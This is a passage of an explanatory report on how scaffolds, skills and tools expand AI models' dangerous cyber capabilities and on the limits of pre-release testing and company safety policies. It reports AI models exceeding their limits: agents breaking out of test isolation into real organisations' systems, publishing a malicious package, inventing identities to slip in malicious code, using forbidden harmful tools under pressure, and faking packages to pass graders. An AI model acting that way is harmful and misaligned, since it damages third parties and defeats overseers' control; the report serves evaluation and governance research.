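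Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, credit the model, writing that they used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches for security flaws. They ran the model in Claude Code on an isolated machine with a program's source code and prompted it to find a flaw. They started separate runs from different files and used a final run to check each report.

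The strongest evidence for their view is an experiment in writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, which Carlini and colleagues repeated with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the 181 successes came from 250 attempts, or 72.4%, across 50 flaws.

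The ExploitBench benchmark compared models in the same scaffold. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program with 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so with any of the flaws in that scaffold, though one did with two of them in a proprietary scaffold. This is a small example of overhang, since the standard scaffold alone would have given that model a score of zero. But two is far below 21, so changing the scaffold did not come close to closing the gap with Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and the benchmark's developers checked the results.

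In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the advantage in finding flaws lies in "the system, not the model". His company, AISLE, sells such a system. He gave eight small, cheap models the specific pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found two flaws, one in each of the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

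Fort acknowledges that he had already found the right code. He also tested six models on a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, running each three times. Only one correctly reported every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time. A scaffold could run a cheap model on every piece of a large program, but this would produce so many false alarms that the system would also need a good way to check them.

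In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much the narrowing had helped. It gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each flaw. None fully identified either flaw in eight attempts. When Semgrep gave them only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always identified the right function and part of how the FreeBSD flaw worked. The models still rarely explained the OpenBSD flaw fully.

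Other companies reported better results with public models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in a workflow that divided the code into chunks, and concludes that public models already had the abilities Anthropic described. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* and its comments discuss scans of curl, a common program for transferring data. A scan with Mythos Preview found one confirmed security flaw. After the developers had fixed it, AISLE found six more. This shows that a scan with a very capable model can miss serious flaws, but not that AISLE's scaffold is better, because the two systems may have used very different amounts of computing.

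The results from August are harder to count as evidence for either side. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how well models find missing permission checks, which can let one user see another's data. The test code contained 144 known flaws of this kind. Mythos Preview found 20, and 14 of the 16 other set-ups in the main comparison found more. But Mythos Preview was available only in Anthropic's security product, which searches for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match its answers to the known flaws. Semgrep says it can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst.

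Mythos Preview wrote exploits far better than other models in an identical scaffold, which suggests that its advantage came from the model. For finding flaws, the scaffold can clearly make a large difference, particularly when it directs the model to the right piece of code. The evidence therefore gives some support to both sides. Older models could recognise flaws that a simple request could miss, but nobody has shown that better scaffolding could make them write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

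### Tools that a command line can't replace

Many plug-ins convert files, do calculations, search text or draw charts, all of which a model can now do with a few lines of code. A model that can run code needs fewer of these plug-ins, and this probably explains much of the narrowing on software tests. The optimists would have a very good case if every plug-in were of this kind.

But a command line can't give a model information that is absent from both its training data and the machines it can reach. In an earlier version of Dan and colleagues' test, one model copied published solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Copying is cheating in a test, but an agent that finds a ready-made answer online in ordinary use has still completed the task.

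When internet access was blocked, some agents that couldn't download a software package wrote a fake one instead. Their work passed when the grader ran on the same machine, but failed on a clean machine, where the fake package was missing.

Private data, credentials and laboratory equipment remain the clearest cases where access through a plug-in can greatly extend what even the best coding agent can do, because better training can't supply them.

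Expert procedures are a less clear case. A model may learn a published procedure in training, or work one out through repeated experiments, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built tools during a simulated attack. Working one out is easiest on a computer, where the agent can see within seconds whether an idea works, and much harder when each experiment takes days and needs special materials. The agents tested on SkillsBench could already run code, and well-chosen skills still produced large gains, which is good evidence that running code doesn't make expert instructions unnecessary.

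### Larger budgets may be widening the gap

The joint exercise found that its two models gained little from using more than 1 million tokens per attempt. One of them restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs, so it often used the extra tokens to repeat itself.

Newer models make better use of a large token budget. AISI found that the success rate on security tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget for an attempt doubles. It limits some tests to 2.5 million tokens but allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks, which is 40 times as many, or about 5.3 doublings. If each doubling added 4 points, for example, a test with the smaller budget would understate the model's success rate by about 21 points.

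AISI says that its token limit and simple scaffold make models look less capable than they are. It keeps them so that it can compare models, and because without them recent models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. It expects budgets above 100 million tokens to help recent models especially, so a fixed-budget test may miss more of a new model's ability than it did of an old one's. This is a serious exception to the optimists' claim, although only people who can pay for such long runs would benefit.

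### Results that would separate the two views

A better experiment would test several generations of models on the same new tasks under four conditions: a command line alone, the best available scaffold, expert-written skills, and access to relevant private data. The tasks would have to be hard enough to leave every model room to improve, and the researchers would have to repeat each condition at several budgets. They could then compare how much of the possible improvement each kind of support produced.

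If the optimists are right, the benefit of a better scaffold should shrink with each model generation, even on tasks unlike those used in training. If it shrinks only for coding, their claim holds only for coding. A steady or growing benefit from skills would support the pessimists, since stronger models would still depend on knowledge that someone else has to supply. Private data should help every generation, so a large benefit from it would be little evidence of whether training has improved elicitation.

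Researchers could also take the best score that testers achieved with an old model at its release and compare it with the score the same unchanged model gets using the scaffolds and skills available 18 months later. A large increase would show how much the original tests had missed, while a small one after a serious effort would support the optimists. The results would be more useful if the tests included biology and other work that is hard to check automatically, because the optimists are least confident about those areas.

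## 2024 to 2026: testing a model for tools that do not exist yet

Comparing a model's scores at release with what it can do 18 months later would measure the overhang directly, but a developer has to choose safeguards before release, when many of the tools that people will attach to the model don't exist yet.

### What a test before release would have to establish

Suppose a developer tests a model in March and plans to offer it for a year. As before, S(T) is the model's score with a set of tools T, and E contains the tool sets that the testers tried. Let F₁ contain every tool set that someone could feasibly give the model by the end of the year, and let D be the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The developer needs to know that

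max { S(T) : T in F₁ } < D

but the tests measure only

max { S(T) : T in E }

More runs with the tools in E make the measured maximum more precise, but no closer to the true maximum if F₁ contains a much better tool. The developer can add a safety margin, but must justify its size without having seen the tools it must cover.

### How much a clean result proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can never set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the wrong prompt, tools or training. The paper cites GPT-4 Turbo's jump in performance on the buffer-overflow problems once it had a debugger. It adds that a model that can do some steps of a dangerous task might learn the missing steps from text in its prompt, and an agent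 skill is text of that kind.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes the milder position that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability.

As a point of logic, Barnett and Thiergart are right. But nobody can prove that a drug is harmless to everyone either, and a large trial without serious side effects is still good evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws this comparison and calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose the question is whether a model produces harmful output at a rate p or only half as often. After n independent prompts with no harmful output, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

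Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A clean test gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. If p is 1%, 138 clean answers halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. If p is 0.1%, 520 clean answers lower the odds by only 23%. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds.

Many published tests are too small even by this standard. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a statistical test against a stated success rate. They found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose a procedure that stops testing once the evidence is strong enough, which can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the ability is absent.

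Running each task once is especially risky. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable model tested did irreversible damage on only one of 20 tasks, but an audit that ran that task once missed the damage 84% of the time. If the runs are independent, an audit would need 18 of them to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. A new tool breaks that assumption, and more attempts without the tool can't show what the model will do with it. Kaur similarly concludes that a test that finds no harmful outputs, however many prompts it covers, barely changes the odds that some method could make the model produce one.

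The lower-bound argument is very strong for unknown tools and much weaker for known ones. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse by particular people, if the testers were better than those people at finding dangerous uses. They think current tests fall well short of this. The testers would also need an advantage that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model, and they would lose most of that advantage if someone published or stole the model's parameters.

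A developer can also make a narrower claim. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* considers it hopeless to prove that no future technique will bring out an ability, and instead suggests claims that depend on forecasts of post-training enhancements. For example, others can check the claim that "this model will stay below the threshold for a year if tools improve no faster than they did last year." They can also easily see the forecast, which is the weakest part of the argument.

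### 40,000 skills make 800 million pairs

Agents often use several tools at once, so testing each tool separately isn't enough. From n tools, a user can choose n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. In February 2026, skills.sh listed slightly more than 40,000 skills, and for a round 40,000 the number of pairs is

40,000 × 39,999 / 2 = 799,980,000

At one minute per test, one machine would need 28 days to try every skill once and about 1,500 years to try every pair once. There are 10.7 trillion groups of three.

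The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. According to *Agent Skills*, the marketplace grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days, an average of about 1,900 a day. Adding that many to a marketplace of 40,000 skills creates more than 70 million new pairs in a day. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million skills, which form about a trillion pairs.

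These numbers make exhaustive testing impossible, but only a small fraction of the tests would be useful. A skill for formatting invoices and one for editing podcasts are very unlikely to give a model a dangerous ability together. Many listings are near copies, and 46.3% of the skills in the February data shared a name with at least one other. Jia and colleagues found that skills reuse a small core of other skills and packages, and that skills that depend on each other often handle different stages of the same workflow. A tester could start with those groups and ignore most of the trillion pairs.

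### Testing by class of tool

A more practical approach is to sort tools into classes and test a few from each. *Agent Skills* divides its collection into 20 classes, such as web search, data processing and infrastructure. That gives 210 possible pairings, 190 between different classes and 20 of a class with itself.

Testing 210 pairs properly is expensive but possible. Suppose testers want to rule out a success rate of 1% or more for every pair, with less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them. A standard correction for making many comparisons divides the 5% by 210, and each pair then needs 831 independent attempts without a success:

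ln(0.05 / 210) / ln(0.99) ≈ 830.1

The total is 174,510 attempts. They would cost about $29 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, though most tests are far shorter and cheaper. Testing all 800 million pairs of skills to the same standard would take nearly 1.9 trillion attempts.

Tools in the same class probably have similar effects. In the joint government exercise, models that lost their Python tool mostly managed with a command line instead. Use is also concentrated. Web search skills made up 1.4% of the listings in February but averaged 1,268 downloads each, compared with 114 for infrastructure skills. Testing the most popular tools in each class would therefore cover much of what ordinary users do.

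A random sample of skills would cover much less of what a determined attacker might do, because an attacker will look for the exceptional tool. The debugging and analysis class alone contained 5,319 skills. If one of them greatly improved a dangerous ability, a random sample of 100 from that class would include it only about 2% of the time.

Testers may also put a tool in the wrong class. In *Agent Skills*, a language model assigned the classes using only each skill's name and description. But a skill can bring in other skills, software packages and outside services. Jia and colleagues found that more than 70% of the packages that skills drew from two large software libraries came in through other skills. They also found that 60–78% of the security-relevant skills that others relied on were similarly hidden from anyone who read only the first skill.

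The most serious problem is that class testing can't cover a new kind of tool. It can cover next year's web search tool fairly well because this year's is similar. But before Singer and colleagues built Incalmo, a tester could have tried every kind of scanner and exploit on Kali Linux without testing anything that turned a model's high-level plan into working commands.

### Giving the model the best tools available

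Evaluators can narrow the gap by testing models with the strongest existing tools. AISI did this in July 2026, when it ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

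Open access lets an agent find tools that the testers have never heard of and so could not put on a fixed list. But the agent can download only what people have published by the day of the test, and it may not recognise the most useful item. Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to load helpful skills even when they were available. Internet access also creates risks for other people, and in this evaluation it led to a serious incident.

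Experts can go further and build a tool that doesn't exist yet. Project Naptime and Incalmo are the best examples, because both revealed abilities that standard tests had missed. The main requirement is skilled labour. A developer that releases a model every few months can't start from scratch each time, although it can reuse a scaffold with later models.

Kaur's calculations suggest that this effort can provide far more evidence than extra prompts. If an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. An ordinary benchmark testing for a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a tester would rarely know the true rates.

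A more powerful tool doesn't always make a better test. If a custom tool does so much of the task itself that it succeeds with safe and dangerous models alike, evaluators can't tell from the result whether a model is dangerous. Experts also tend to build tools for threats they have already thought of, while an attacker may think of a different one.

### Training the model during the test

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting does not, as it did for the smaller models in the ReAct experiments. Testers can likewise fine-tune a model to use a particular tool or to stop refusing requests. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests and, ideally, good access to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

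An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how much training can change a test result, although it concerned the model's willingness to cause harm more than its skill. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In a later simulation of an attack on another company, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so.

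Training requires computing power and access to the model's parameters or to a training service. METR had only OpenAI's limited training service for GPT-4, and many outside testers have less access. Training can also produce a more dangerous model, which the testers then have to keep secure.

Training a model for a test works best when testers have examples of success for it to learn from. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can provide examples of a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered. The same applies to a tool that nobody has built. Testers can train a model to use unfamiliar tools in general, and good results would be a warning, but they can't let it practise with a particular tool that someone will publish next year.

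### PropensityBench: dangerous tools that are only simulated

A tester can also describe a tool that doesn't exist and simulate what happens when a model calls it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study whether models would misuse dangerous tools if they had them. The test has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). Each scenario comes in six versions with different kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks in total.

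The test works like this:

1. The model gets a job to do, a safe tool and a harmful tool. The instructions say that either tool would complete the job, but they forbid the harmful one and explain the damage it would cause.
2. The safe tool always returns an error, even when the model uses it correctly. The error message makes clear that the model didn't cause the problem.
3. If the model hasn't used the harmful tool after up to 12 turns, it receives a message that adds pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace the model. There are up to 12 such messages, each stronger than the last.
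4. The run ends when the model calls the harmful tool or the messages run out.

The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the harmful tool at least once. Sehwag and colleagues also repeated the test with harmless-sounding names. For example, they renamed a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" (gaining access rights that a user shouldn't have) as one for enabling "direct log access", but kept the warning about its consequences. These are the results for seven of the 12 models, with the average for all 12:

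| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

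When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, the models identified the harmful tool as against the rules in more than 99% of cases, so a failure to recognize the violation doesn't explain the results. The effect of the tool names suggests that several models responded more to alarming words than to the consequences described in their instructions.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of pressure. A run with every pressure message could last 156 turns, compared with 12 without any, so the model had many more chances to make a harmful call. But pressure clearly affected some models. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message.

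PropensityBench measures whether models choose to use a harmful tool, not whether they could do the harm themselves. The tool needs no inputs and always works, so using it takes no skill in biology or hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.0% therefore doesn't mean that it could carry out 79% of the attacks. Models' scores also had almost no correlation (about 0.10) with their ratings on a public leaderboard of general ability.

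The test therefore can't measure capability overhang, but it can give a developer some evidence in advance about whether its model would use one of these tools against instructions if a marketplace later offered a real version. That evidence is less useful when the danger comes from the user, because a model that never chooses a forbidden tool on its own might still use one when a person asks it to.

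Simulated tools are easy to run, but good scenarios take work to write. Sehwag and colleagues had language models write them and 54 human reviewers check them. Testers also have to imagine each tool in advance. To measure ability, they would need the simulation to return realistic results for the model to interpret, and a mistake in those results could make the model look better or worse than it is.

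### Testing again after release

Testers can try a new tool with a model that people are already using, as Glazunov and Brand did with GPT-4 Turbo. Similarly, in October 2026 Anthropic ran newly designed tests of reckless behaviour on models it had already released. In one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic said its testing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

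Later tests avoid having to guess what a future tool will do, but they cost money for every model still in use, and someone has to decide what should trigger them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require recurring tests and a new assessment after any material change in performance.

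Even regular testing, once every three months, could have missed the whole surge of new skills in early 2026. And when a test does find a problem, it is too late to fix the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

### When a realistic test reaches real systems

As tests match real use more closely, agents can do more harm during them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security evaluation had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

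Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, found in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Testers therefore need to check that the environment is sealed rather than rely on the prompt's description of it. Each test also needs explicit limits on what the model may attack and a monitor that can stop it.

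Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by the models. In October, it changed this assessment after concluding that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs of a real network, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better prompt would probably have helped but might not have been enough.

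The internet connection in AISI's incident was intentional. In 10 of its 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Some prompts mistakenly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but it also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

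Anthropic now asks outside security testers to keep evaluations offline by default, check the isolation before each one, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the agent as it works. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that might turn out to be false. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding finer controls over what agents can reach.

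A simulated internet is safer, but it can change the behaviour that testers want to measure. In Anthropic's recreation of the incidents, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it believed the situation was at least partly fake. That belief was correct, so the results may not show what the models would do on a real network.

Sealing a test also removes tools that an agent would have in ordinary use. Testers can put copies of useful software inside the sealed environment, which restores many of those tools without exposing anyone else's systems. But the testers have to choose what to copy, so the agent cannot find a tool that they overlooked.

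## 2025 and 2026: what company policies, laws and marketplaces require

Most of the largest AI developers have promised to test their models with tools before release. Several have also promised to reassess models already in use, but usually only after changes they make themselves. A new third-party plug-in rarely requires anyone to test a model again.

These promises appear in frontier safety policies, documents in which a company describes the abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Seven had committed to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies adopt these policies voluntarily, although some laws now refer to them.

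### Which tools the tests include

Of the elicitation clauses that METR quotes, only Microsoft's mentions plug-ins by name. Microsoft kept the clause when it revised its policy in February 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" among the ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

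Microsoft's clause lists plug-ins as one example in a series joined by "or", so its testers could comply by using fine-tuning or better prompts alone. The clause also applies only to the company's deeper assessment, which a model undergoes if it first does well on general benchmarks.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains more detail about how the company tests agents. Meta promises to use a scaffold optimised for the task and a generous token budget, which can extend until performance stops improving. Its staff also check the test records for failures that would be easy to fix. For cybersecurity, the test setup depends on the planned release. Meta tests the base model if it will only use the model internally, adds scaffolding and tools if customers will have access, and adds fine-tuning if it will publish the parameters.

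In the version of its policy that METR quotes, OpenAI promises to test with "the best presently-available scaffolds". Google DeepMind promises to use "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the tests resemble the systems people are likely to build with the model. Amazon promises to find the "outer bounds" of a model's dangerous abilities, but the clauses METR quotes from its policy don't mention tools.

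Anthropic's policy has become less specific about how to test models with tools. Until February 2026, it required at least basic fine-tuning for tool use, and the company promised to consider what scaffolds and expert prompts could add. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead requires regular Risk Reports. The rules on their contents require capability evaluations and their results but let Anthropic choose the tools. The company does test with tools, for example in its work on simulated networks. The change mainly affects outsiders, who have fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

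### Whose resources the testers have to match

Nobody can test every tool, so several companies limit testing to what a particular attacker could obtain. Microsoft says its testers' elicitation effort should be extrapolated to the resources of people who might misuse the model. OpenAI's policy similarly refers to the adversary in its threat model, its account of who might cause harm and how. Anthropic's earlier policy referred to "realistic attackers" and assumed that they might get past the model's safeguards or steal its parameters.

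Matching a test to an attacker's skills and budget is a sensible way to decide which tools count as feasible, but the test can become outdated when researchers publish new tools. A lone amateur couldn't have built Incalmo, the toolkit that let models attack whole networks, so a test based on the amateur's skills and budget would leave it out. Once researchers publish a toolkit like that, the amateur can install it without any more skill or money. Meta's promise to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" has the same weakness, because the ecosystem keeps growing after the test.

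Meta also considers which tools to exclude. In its plans for possible future tests of models that control drones or other machinery, it would ignore scaffolding software if the model contributed little to the result. This is a reasonable way to avoid crediting a model with work done by a tool. The company might also test only with publicly available scaffolds, on the assumption that anyone with a much better private one could probably build a specialised model anyway. This is less convincing, because a small research group built Incalmo around other companies' models, and a private scaffold can become public at any time.

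### Safety margins without numbers

In its policy, OpenAI accepts that a single round of testing gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. This is a reason for a safety margin, but the passage doesn't set one. Microsoft's policy has a heading that includes the words "safety buffer", but the text below it only requires the company to retest the model after adding safeguards, until it can rate the model's dangerous abilities as low or medium. The text gives no figure for how much a model might improve later.

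Anthropic's first policy did give a figure, a sixfold buffer to allow for models becoming more capable as the company scaled them up. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, because it couldn't predict improvements with enough confidence using its techniques. Some of its tests had also lacked basic methods, such as taking the best of several answers. The company thought the resulting risk was minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. More frequent tests are more likely to catch new tools but leave testers less time to use those tools well.

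Meta's cybersecurity rule comes closest to a margin that an outsider could check. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't deploy it as planned until it has taken harder tests. The difference in difficulty between the two sets of tests works as a margin.

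The protection still depends on which tools the simple tests use. GPT-4 Turbo's results with Project Naptime's tools show how easily a model can cross a 75% line. Meta now promises to test with tools before giving customers access, so it would probably catch a case like that one, but it couldn't catch a similar effect from a tool published the following month.

The lack of numbers extends beyond tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on how clearly they define the amount of risk they would accept. Without such a definition, it is hard to judge whether any margin is large enough. The scores are based on written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy suggests.

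### What prompts a developer to test again

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, and in June a stranger publishes a skill that makes the model much better at a dangerous task. The table lists the main events that would prompt each company to reassess the model. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon come from the policies METR quoted in December 2025, and the last column is this report's own judgement.

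| Company | What prompts a new assessment | Would the new skill prompt one? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Six months since the last check, or a material change in the model's risk profile | Yes, but perhaps only a general check |
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months, or the release of a significantly more capable model | The next report would cover the model, perhaps without new tests |
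| Meta | A release with major changes, or circumstances that alter the earlier risk assessment | Only if Meta learned what the skill could do |
| OpenAI | A new model, or a significant change in how the company offers an existing one | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind | A new version with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance | Probably not |
| Amazon | A major update to the model | Probably not |

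Meta's policy mentions the "integration of new tools, scaffolding, or workflows" as a possible reason for a new report. This applies when Meta releases a changed version of its own model, not when a customer installs a skill.

Microsoft's six-monthly check fits the problem best, because its stated purpose includes tracking progress in "fine-tuning and tooling". But the check uses benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning, software engineering and tool use. A skill that greatly improves performance on one narrow task, as happened with intrusion detection in SkillsBench, might not affect scores on any of them. Microsoft intends to replace these benchmarks with more direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests improve.

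Anthropic's earlier policy treated six months of accumulated progress in elicitation as a reason for a comprehensive new assessment, even if the model hadn't changed. The company chose a period of time because it had no way to measure the progress directly.

Assessing models at fixed intervals is crude, but it works even when nobody at the company has heard of a new plug-in. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, and suggests computing power as an indicator of performance. A plug-in doesn't increase the computing power used to train a model, so only the three-month rule would prompt a new assessment.

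### What European and Californian rules add

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". It also requires elicitation to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

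The code also requires developers to monitor their models after release and run lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, user access or "affordances", among other things. An affordance is roughly something that a model's surroundings allow it to do, so access to a new tool could well count. If a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must reassess the risk and update its report to the EU's AI Office. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

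Under these rules, a developer could have to do a full reassessment because of the skill published in June if it had good reason to think the skill mattered. The duty to monitor makes it harder for the developer to avoid finding out whether it did. But developers choose their own trigger points, and a developer that chose only dates and training runs would have no specific duty to check marketplaces.

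California's Senate Bill 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The provisions that METR quotes do not mention tools, scaffolds or plug-ins. A skill written by a third party doesn't modify the model, and the developer hasn't deployed anything new, so the skill probably wouldn't require the developer to publish a new summary.

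California's law may still give some force to the clauses about tools in developers' safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company that has promised in writing to test with plug-ins could break the law by not doing so. It remains unclear what would count as a violation, and many companies have given themselves room with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". On tools, the law can be only as strict as the framework each developer chooses to write, and the penalty gives developers a reason to keep new promises vague.

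### The case for testing whole systems

All these rules start with the model, and some researchers think that this is the wrong place to start. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model can't establish how a product built on it will behave. They write the behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

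where M is the model, S is everything built around it, including its prompts, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them. If S and C can vary, then knowing M isn't enough to work out B.

Their example is two medical assistants that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone couldn't distinguish the two products.

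To test the argument, Vishwarupe and colleagues held three models fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They used four prompts: a plain one, one that told the model to ask for missing details, one that told it to propose a plan first, and one that told it to help the user check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which produced 180 transcripts. Two people who didn't know which prompt had produced which transcript scored them from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for helping the user to check the answer, on the 12 questions that left out important details:

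| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan first | Help to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude got a perfect score with the same instruction, which made no difference to GPT-4o. Llama did best with the plain prompt, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that a scaffold tested with one model will have the same effect on another.

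The experiment is small and gives only indirect evidence about capability overhang, because it changed prompts rather than tools and measured how models treat users rather than which dangerous tasks they can complete. Claude's perfect score partly shows that it followed instructions, since the prompt asked for the behaviour the scorers were looking for. The experiments with debuggers, attack toolkits and skills are much stronger evidence that what surrounds a model can change what it can do.

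Vishwarupe and colleagues also claim that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the model, sets only an upper limit on how well a deployed system will behave. Their own results fit this claim poorly, because a better prompt raised Claude's score far above its score with the plain prompt. For dangerous abilities, a test of the model alone gives a lower limit, as long as people can add tools.

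The researchers' proposal is useful for both purposes. They say anyone who publishes a test result should state which scaffold they used, whether they varied it and which combinations of model, scaffold and setting the result covers. "Not measured" would be an acceptable answer. A developer could then report that its model failed a hacking test with a command line but that nobody had tried it with a specialised toolkit. Critics worry that results from different systems would be impossible to compare. The researchers suggest using the same fixed scaffold for every model, which would make comparisons easier but wouldn't show the most that any model can do.

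### Why tests by the developer still matter

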